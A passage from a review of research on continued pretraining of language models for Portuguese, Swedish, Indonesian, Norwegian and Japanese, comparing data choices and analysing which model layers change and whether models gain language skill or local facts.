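Changing which Portuguese text a model reads also changes what it gains. In the Curió-Edu study, Almeida and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, the base model of Curió 7B, on only the educational part of Curió 7B's corpus. They scored each page with classifiers trained to recognise educational and scientific content, and kept the pages that scored above a threshold. This left about 10 billion tokens, which the model read twice. They also report results for a model trained on the same total, 20 billion tokens, of unfiltered text. The table shows scores on *PoETa v2* on the NPM scale, where 0 is the score expected from guessing.

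| Category | 100 billion unfiltered tokens | 20 billion unfiltered tokens | 10 billion educational tokens, read twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 34.6 | 32.9 | 37.6 |
| Brazil | 36.3 | 33.1 | 40.3 |
| Exams | 22.2 | 21.9 | 29.9 |
| General knowledge | 37.6 | 40.8 | 46.5 |
| Mathematics | 10.5 | 11.5 | 14.4 |

The educational model did better in every category and used a fifth of the computing that the full corpus needed. Its overall score is uncertain because the paper's text gives 36.3 and its table gives 37.57. Both numbers also appear in the table as the unfiltered model's scores for Brazil and general knowledge, so one of them may be a copying error. The educational model is ahead with either figure.

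The general-knowledge result doesn't fit well with the argument Pires and colleagues made from the Sabiá experiment, that a few billion tokens of Portuguese could hardly add to the knowledge an English-trained model needs for translated tests. All three general-knowledge tests here are translated, and the gains reported for Curió 7B imply that Llama 2 started at about 35 on them. The 100 billion unfiltered tokens added 2 points, as Pires and colleagues would have expected, but the educational text added 11. Better reading of Portuguese probably doesn't explain all of this gain, because Llama 2 7B could already do translated puzzles about as well in Portuguese as in English. The model may have learned new school facts, or reading facts again in Portuguese may have made it easier to recall what it had learned in English. There is no way to tell which without English versions of the tests, and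 three tests are few.

On the Brazilian tasks, the educational text added about 15 points to Llama 2's score and the unfiltered text added 11. School pages about Brazilian history or geography could account for the difference. But the tasks include exams, and a filter for educational content favours pages that reprint past exam papers with their answers. The model trained on educational text also did slightly better than the one trained on unfiltered text on social media posts (41.0 against 39.2), where school pages have no obvious advantage. Almeida and colleagues suggest that part of the improvement came from removing noisy pages, which would help on all tasks.

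None of this held for a model with 1.1 billion parameters, which scored 14.4 overall with the unfiltered corpus and 13.7 with the educational one. The educational text gave a better score on Brazil (11.5 against 9.9) but worse scores on exams (−2.5 against −0.8) and general knowledge (17.6 against 19.3). A model this small may lack the capacity to absorb denser material, but it is hard to draw firm conclusions from scores this low.

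### More Portuguese or more English

Curió 1.1B scored higher in Portuguese than a version of TinyLlama trained on more English, which suggests that not all further training raises Portuguese scores. The table gives the scores from *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*. Both models started from the version of TinyLlama trained on 1 trillion tokens of English.

| Training | NPM on the first version of Poeta |
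|---|---|
| 1 trillion tokens of English | 17.4 |
| 2 trillion tokens of English | 20.9 |
| 1 trillion of English, then about 100 billion of Portuguese | 27.1 |
| No English, 120 billion of Portuguese read twice | 14.9 |

The paper's text gives the amount of Portuguese as 100 billion tokens, but its table gives 120 billion. With either figure, Portuguese raised the score more than twenty times as much per token as the additional English did. The additional English raised the score by 3.5 points, presumably by making the model more capable in general.

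The comparison gives little evidence on whether the Portuguese gain comes from language or knowledge, because the average combines native and translated tests and the model was too weak for its results on Brazilian questions to be very informative. The same paper also compares three Portuguese web corpora of roughly similar size, and mC4, an older collection, gave clearly worse results than the other two. Studies that relate scores to the number of target-language tokens, as the Japanese comparisons did, do not account for this difference in quality.

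### Swedish newspapers

News text is rich in local facts, so it is useful for testing what a model can learn. In *Reading the News*, Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) used 14.6 million Swedish articles that the publisher Bonnier News had printed since 1991, about 8.5 billion tokens after cleaning. Their base models were two versions of Mistral's Ministral 3, which already handled Swedish fairly well.

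They first tried eight mixtures on the 3-billion-parameter version, adding code, English and general Swedish text to the news in every combination, each at 10% of the tokens. They call the added text "replay" because it resembles material the model has seen before. The base model averaged 39.7 on six newsroom tasks. Training on news alone lowered that to 37.0, and the mixture with all three additions raised it to 41.5. Adding only code brought the score back to 40.0, so the added text need not be English to prevent the drop. The differences between mixtures are small, though, and some are probably noise. For example, news with both English and Swedish added scored 39.0, below the base model, even though adding either one alone had given 40.

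General Swedish text raised quiz scores in every mixture that contained it. Borggren and colleagues suspect that this text, which includes Swedish Wikipedia, supplies background facts that journalists assume readers know.

The 8-billion-parameter version was trained on the best mixture, once by updating all the weights and once with LoRA. The scores in the table are on different scales. The three writing tasks are scored by overlap with the journalist's own version, and most of the others are scaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100.

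| Test | Base model | Full training | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing headlines | 18.4 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| Writing opening paragraphs | 25.8 | 29.9 | 31.1 |
| Writing summaries | 42.5 | 43.8 | 44.4 |
| Classifying articles by topic | 72.8 | 72.4 | 68.9 |
| Finding the main people and places | 30.0 | 28.3 | 29.8 |
| News quiz | 60.1 | 68.9 | 71.4 |
| Facts about Sweden | 20.6 | 40.8 | 42.2 |
| Telling grammatical sentences from faulty ones | 51.7 | 39.6 | 59.9 |
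| MMLU, translated into Swedish | 58.1 | 30.6 | 53.3 |

The models wrote better news copy and had more knowledge, but they did no better at sorting articles or extracting names from them. Borggren and colleagues suggest that classifying a text takes no particular journalistic skill, so the base model's general skills were already enough.

Scores on facts about Sweden doubled, and better Swedish is unlikely to be the main reason. With full training, the facts score rose by 20 points even though the model became 12 points worse at judging Swedish grammar and lost almost half its score on translated MMLU. Some of these losses may reflect damaged few-shot ability, as in the Basque experiment, but such damage would probably have lowered the facts score too. With LoRA, the grammar score rose by 8 points and the facts score by 22, which is also a larger gain in facts than one would expect from better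 Swedish alone.

The quiz is less independent than the facts test, because it comes from one of the publisher's own publications and its questions may follow what the newspapers covered. No one outside the project can repeat the experiment, since the articles and models are proprietary. Ministral's training data is undisclosed, so the model may already have been trained on some of the articles.

LoRA worked better here than it did for Basque, probably because Ministral had less Swedish to learn and so could tolerate a tighter limit on how much its weights changed. The team also added an "instruct vector", the same technique as the chat vector in the Estonian study. It greatly improved the LoRA model's headlines (21.3 to 29.8) but lowered its scores on the quiz (71.4 to 67.0) and on facts about Sweden (42.2 to 38.6). The vector gave almost no improvement on trivia in Estonian either.

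### Text in the target language without local content

A more radical change is to train on English web pages machine-translated into, for example, Indonesian. These pages supply Indonesian words and grammar but keep the content of the English web. If local knowledge comes from content, a model trained on them should do well on general tests and poorly on local ones. The main experiments used models trained from scratch, so they are only indirect evidence about continued pretraining, where the base model already has knowledge from English.

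In *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) translated 100 billion tokens of educational English web text into nine languages, one sentence at a time. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the translations and the English original. It averaged 43.9% on tests of understanding and common sense in the nine languages, ahead of models of similar size that were trained on far more text, such as Llama 3.2 (40.6%) and Gemma 3 (42.7%).

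The model did badly on tests that native speakers had written from scratch. In one of these, COPAL-ID, the task is to choose the likely cause or effect of an event in Indonesian daily life from two options, so guessing gives 50%. The model scored 48.8%. Wang and colleagues then continued its pretraining on 90 billion more tokens, about 40 billion of them real web text across the ten languages.

| Test | Translated text only | After adding real web text |
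|---|---|---|
| Understanding and common sense, nine languages | 43.9 | 45.0 |
| French grammar and vocabulary | 65.1 | 74.8 |
| Indonesian reasoning about local culture | 48.8 | 57.6 |

Adding roughly 4 billion tokens of real text per language changed scores little on the general tests but raised them a lot on the other two. The French result suggests that translated text lacks more than local content. Translated text also teaches the language imperfectly, because it lacks idioms and carries over English phrasing. The experiment had no control model trained on another 90 billion translated tokens, so longer training may explain some of the gains. It probably does not explain most of them, because the general tests would then have improved more as well.

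In *MultiSynt/MT*, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues (2026) translated about 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages. Using the same architecture and settings, they trained small models from scratch on 100 billion tokens of either translated text or native web pages. On standard tests in Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translated text scored about 15% higher, and they reached the other models' final score after only 28 billion tokens. Many of these tests are themselves translations from English.

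For Norwegian, two models were trained on native text and two on translations, and all four were evaluated at 11 checkpoints. The models trained on native text did better throughout at completing Norwegian idioms and answering quiz questions from the public broadcaster NRK, in both written standards of Norwegian. The models trained on translations were ahead by the later checkpoints on common sense and elementary science tests adapted from English. With model size and amount of training held constant, the ranking thus depended on where the questions came from.

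Models trained on translated text did worse on both the idiom test, which concerns language, and the quiz, which concerns knowledge. The shortfall in language may be narrow, however. In blind comparisons of texts written by the models, people preferred the models trained on native text in five of six languages, but in Norwegian Bokmål they preferred the models trained on translations. These comparisons had only 20 to 243 judgments per language. If the Bokmål preference is real, the models trained on translations wrote more fluent Norwegian but knew less about Norway.

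Idahl and colleagues note that the English pages in their comparison had passed a stricter filter than the native ones, so the source texts differed in quality as well as origin. Better source text could explain why the models trained on translated pages did better on standard tests, but not why they did worse on Norwegian quizzes. Each model was trained only once, so small differences are weak evidence, but the Norwegian result appeared with two native corpora and two translation systems.

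Other work supports the same conclusion with less direct evidence. In *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, Velasco and Roque (2025) pretrained models on machine-translated text, then continued training them on 1 billion tokens of native text for Indonesian and 2.5 billion for Tamil. These models predicted native text better than models trained only on the same amount of native text. But at detecting toxic comments in Indonesian, which depends on knowing what people there find offensive, models trained on native text scored 3 to 11 points higher than those trained on translations. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) warns that translated text may leave models without the world knowledge that native speakers share, though its experiments did not test this.

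The most useful experiment would be to continue pretraining two copies of one English-trained base model, one on native text and the other on an equal amount of translated text, and then test both on questions about local topics in English and the other language. The Basque team's control with translated instructions came close, but it used translated exercises rather than ordinary prose.

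## What changes inside the model

Continued pretraining usually leaves a model's structure unchanged, so each parameter in the adapted model has a counterpart in the base model. Researchers can measure how much each one changed, or copy parts of one model into the other. The results fit the view that continued pretraining mostly changes how a model handles the language and leaves its general abilities in place. They are weaker evidence about local knowledge, because a test that requires no local facts can't show whether a model has gained or lost any.

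### Layers and the shared middle

A language model is a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and each layer adjusts these numbers. A typical layer has an attention block and a feedforward block. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, for example to make a verb agree with a subject several words back. The feedforward block then processes each token separately, and many researchers think it stores much of the model's factual knowledge.

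*Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier studies, which found that a model's early layers combine tokens in language-specific ways, its middle layers use representations that languages largely share, and its final layers convert the result back into a particular language. A Basque sentence and its English translation should therefore have more similar representations in the middle layers than in the early or final ones.

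Bandarkar and colleagues measured this with sentences in English and their translations into 13 languages, from French to Bambara. At each layer they compared every token of a sentence with every token of its translation, so they did not have to match words one to one. Their score is

Σ*h*₁₂ / √(Σ*h*₁₁ × Σ*h*₂₂),

where *h*₁₂ measures the strength of the similarity pattern between the two versions of a sentence, *h*₁₁ and *h*₂₂ measure the same thing within each version, and the sums run over all the sentences. In conventional models the score rose smoothly towards the middle layers and fell in the final ones.

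Some newer "hybrid" models reduce computation by replacing most attention blocks with recurrent ones, which keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every token. In these models, the similarity between languages changed abruptly around the remaining full-attention layers. When each hybrid was paired with the closest conventional model, similarity was lower in the hybrid for all 13 languages in one pair, and for 11 and 10 of the 13 in two others. A fourth pair gave mixed results. Findings about which layers matter in Llama models may therefore not carry over to hybrids such as Qwen3.5.

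### Swapping layers between the base and adapted models

In *Disentangling Continued Pre-Training*, Tran, Tran and colleagues (2026) studied what continued pretraining does to this arrangement across a range of language families, scripts, model sizes and architectures. They conclude that the model keeps its task-solving ability in a shared "semantic hub", while "interface" layers adjust to the new mix of tokens.

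Their main evidence is a layer-swapping experiment, which replaces layers in one model with those at the same positions in another. Swapping half of the parameters between a base model and its adapted version reduced performance by only 0.3%. A mixture of the two should have worked badly if continued pretraining had reorganised the whole network, so the swapped half apparently does nearly the same job in both.

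This may be partly because the two models share an ancestor, which makes their parts easier to combine. The chat vector in the Estonian study also depended on a shared ancestor. But performance fell substantially when Tran and colleagues swapped the attention components. Attention parameters had also changed more than feedforward parameters during continued pretraining, and their changes correlated more strongly with language-specific neurons, the units that respond mainly to one language.

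Attention blocks change more than feedforward blocks, which suggests that the model mainly gains linguistic competence. Agreement and word order depend on relations between tokens, which attention handles, so a model learning a new language would need to adjust its attention blocks. If feedforward blocks hold most of the facts, their smaller changes also suggest that the model learned few new facts.

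That last step is doubtful, because how far a parameter moves is a poor measure of what the model has learned. For example, the model that Elhady and colleagues trained only on Basque changed far more than the one they trained on both Basque and English, but it did worse on the Basque tests. A model might also store thousands of new facts through small changes to its feedforward blocks.

### Whether a swap could reveal local knowledge

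The 0.3% figure is weak evidence about local knowledge unless many of the questions depended on it. Translated and global tests could not have detected a loss of local facts, and a mixed collection could easily miss one. For example, Latxa 70B gained 13.4 points on local questions in English. If one question in 45 were of that kind, a swap that erased the whole gain would lower the average by only 0.3 points.

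A better test would be to replace the middle layers of Latxa 70B with those of Llama 2 70B and ask the local *BertaQA* questions in English. If the score stayed near Latxa's 62.6, the new facts would have to be outside the swapped layers. If it fell towards Llama's 49.2 while the global score held steady, the facts would probably be inside them. The global questions are a control, because a swap can also damage the model in general.

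### Disagreement about which layers matter

Other experiments suggest that the middle layers change during continued pretraining. *Specializing Without Forgetting* (2026) reports on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, after continued pretraining on 32 languages from five families. By blending the base and adapted parameters, the researchers identified six middle layers as the most promising to preserve. Restoring the base model's parameters in the middle layers raised reading comprehension by 5.9 points but lowered translation scores by 3.5 points on ChrF, which measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a human one.

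So the training weakened something general in those layers while teaching them something useful for translation. The hub seems to have some linguistic function too. Freezing the six layers during training, or penalising changes to them, also gave better reading comprehension than the base model had. The adapted models still predicted text in the new languages better than the base model, so much of the language learning must have happened outside those layers. However, reading comprehension tests supply the relevant facts in a passage, so the comprehension gain does not show where any local knowledge was stored.

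*Freeze Deep, Train Shallow* (2026) places the general abilities nearer the output. In models of several sizes, the deep layers changed the probability of the right answer most, while the shallow layers, near the input, were more sensitive to disturbance. Training the shallow layers and freezing the deep ones gave better scores than training all the layers on C-Eval and CMMLU, two Chinese exam collections. Some of the questions are about China, so the shallow layers may have learned some local facts. But the exams also cover mathematics and science, and a model that forgets less will score higher on those without learning anything about China.

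*ELO* trains only the first and last layers on the target language, which proved the most important in earlier experiments. It then puts them back into the original model and briefly trains all the layers so that they fit together. This agrees with the idea that the first and last layers act as an interface.

By contrast, *The Hidden Space of Transformer Language Adapters* (2024) describes a change spread across the whole network. The researchers added small trainable blocks, called adapters, to each layer of English models to adapt them to languages including Hebrew, Arabic, German and French. The adapters shifted the models' predictions gradually, and no small group of them produced the whole shift.

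Differences in training method may explain some of the disagreement. An adapter adds to a layer's output and leaves the original parameters alone, while full training can rewrite any layer. The studies also measure a layer's importance differently, using the probability of an answer in one, perplexity in another, and scores after restoring old parameters in a third. A layer can matter for predicting Hebrew text and make no difference to a reading test. None of these measures was designed to find newly learned facts.

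### Following facts through biomedical training

The biomedical study mentioned earlier, *Tracing Multilingual Knowledge Acquisition Dynamics in Domain Adaptation*, tracked the model's knowledge of individual facts rather than changes in its layers. The researchers wrote the test from the training text, so they knew the model had read the answers. They sampled 10,000 paired abstracts from J-STAGE, a Japanese collection of research papers, and used several language models to pick out sentences that state a fact. GPT-4.1 turned each fact into two four-choice items, a fill-in-the-blank copy of the sentence and a reworded question. For example, "Basal cell adenoma is a rare type of salivary gland tumor" became a question asking which rare tumour can occur in the salivary glands.

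The base model, llm-jp-3-13B, already handled both Japanese and English well, so better comprehension can explain little of its gains. The experiment therefore separates knowledge from comprehension better than most, but it is less like adapting an English-trained model. The researchers trained one copy on half a billion tokens of Japanese abstracts and exercises based on them, and another on the same amount in English, each for four passes. The table shows how the answers changed, as a percentage of all questions.

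| Training text | Questions | Newly right | Newly wrong | Right both times | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | Original wording, in Japanese | 33.9 | 3.7 | 42.0 | 20.4 |
| Japanese | Reworded, in Japanese | 23.0 | 4.2 | 30.8 | 42.0 |
| Japanese | Reworded, in English | 10.6 | 7.5 | 25.2 | 56.7 |
| English | Reworded, in Japanese | 12.7 | 9.2 | 25.7 | 52.3 |

The net gain of about 3 points across languages is the difference between larger gains and losses, which the researchers interpret as transfer that forgetting largely cancelled out. Some of these gains and losses probably come from guessing, because the model began with only about 33% of the English questions right and chance is 25%. But the net gain is about four standard errors above zero if the answers are independent, so a little knowledge did transfer from Japanese to English.

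Translated abstracts can leave things out, but most of the failure can't be due to the Japanese abstracts lacking the facts in the English questions. One of the researchers checked 50 questions per language and rated how well the abstract in the other language supported each fact. The averages were 1.68 and 1.76 out of 2.

### Memory tied to wording

The model's memory was closely tied to the exact wording of its training text. In another experiment, the researchers altered 2,000 training passages and measured how well the model predicted them. By the end of training, perplexity (converted from the reported losses) was about 1.4 on the original passages, so the model had nearly memorised them. Perplexity was 3.6 when the researchers changed the grammar of 40% of the sentences but kept the vocabulary, and 8.2 when they translated 40%.

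The scores can also rise without the model becoming more likely to state the fact. The model's answer to each question is the choice with the lowest loss, the average of −ln *p* over its tokens. The loss on the right answer fell early in training, then rose as the model overfitted the exact text. Accuracy kept improving for a while because the losses on the wrong answers rose faster, an effect the researchers call "loss shielding". For example, if the loss on the right answer goes from 3.0 to 3.5 while the loss on the best wrong answer goes from 2.9 to 4.0, the model now picks the right answer, although it assigns that answer a lower probability than before.

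This matters for other tests scored the same way, including *BertaQA*. A higher score shows that the model has learned to tell the right answer from the alternatives, which is a kind of knowledge, but it may still be unable to produce the answer on its own. The same study's researchers note that they did not examine what the models write.

### Stored once or once per language

Biomedical accuracy rose far more in the language of the training text than in the other language, and the same happened at 3.7 and 7.2 billion parameters. Transfer into Chinese was also weak. If the model had stored each fact once, in a form that both languages could use, accuracy should have risen by similar amounts in Japanese and English. The facts may be stored separately for each language, or stored once but easily retrieved only in the training language. Test scores can't distinguish these possibilities, and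 the study did not look for where individual facts are stored.

In one study, a model's predictions of Japanese abstracts improved only briefly while it trained on English, and the improvement was concentrated in the English words, numbers and punctuation within them. Transfer seems to depend heavily on tokens that appear in both languages. This supports the earlier suggestion that shared names helped Llama 2 use facts in English that it had learned from Basque newspapers.

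To try to link the languages, the researchers then trained llm-jp-3-13B once on the English abstracts, mixed with an equal amount of other text that did not contain the tested facts, and asked the questions in Japanese.

| Text added to the English abstracts | Newly right | Newly wrong | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Japanese medical abstracts | 11.6 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| Medical translations | 12.0 | 4.3 | 7.7 |
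| Medical text in Japanese and Latin script | 10.8 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| General web translations | 10.3 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Translations from other sciences | 10.1 | 8.3 | 1.8 |

Medical translations added less than 3 points for twice the training. General translations between English and Japanese did not help, which suggests that the model lacked specific vocabulary. In the opposite direction, from Japanese to English, ordinary English medical text worked better than any of the translations.

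Medical abstracts also repeat a given fact less often than newspapers and general web text, and earlier research that the biomedical study cites found that models accumulate facts through repeated exposure. The 3-point transfer is therefore a poor predictor of how well local knowledge from a general corpus would transfer, but it is a reason for caution for someone who adapts a model to Portuguese legal or medical text and expects to use the new facts in English.
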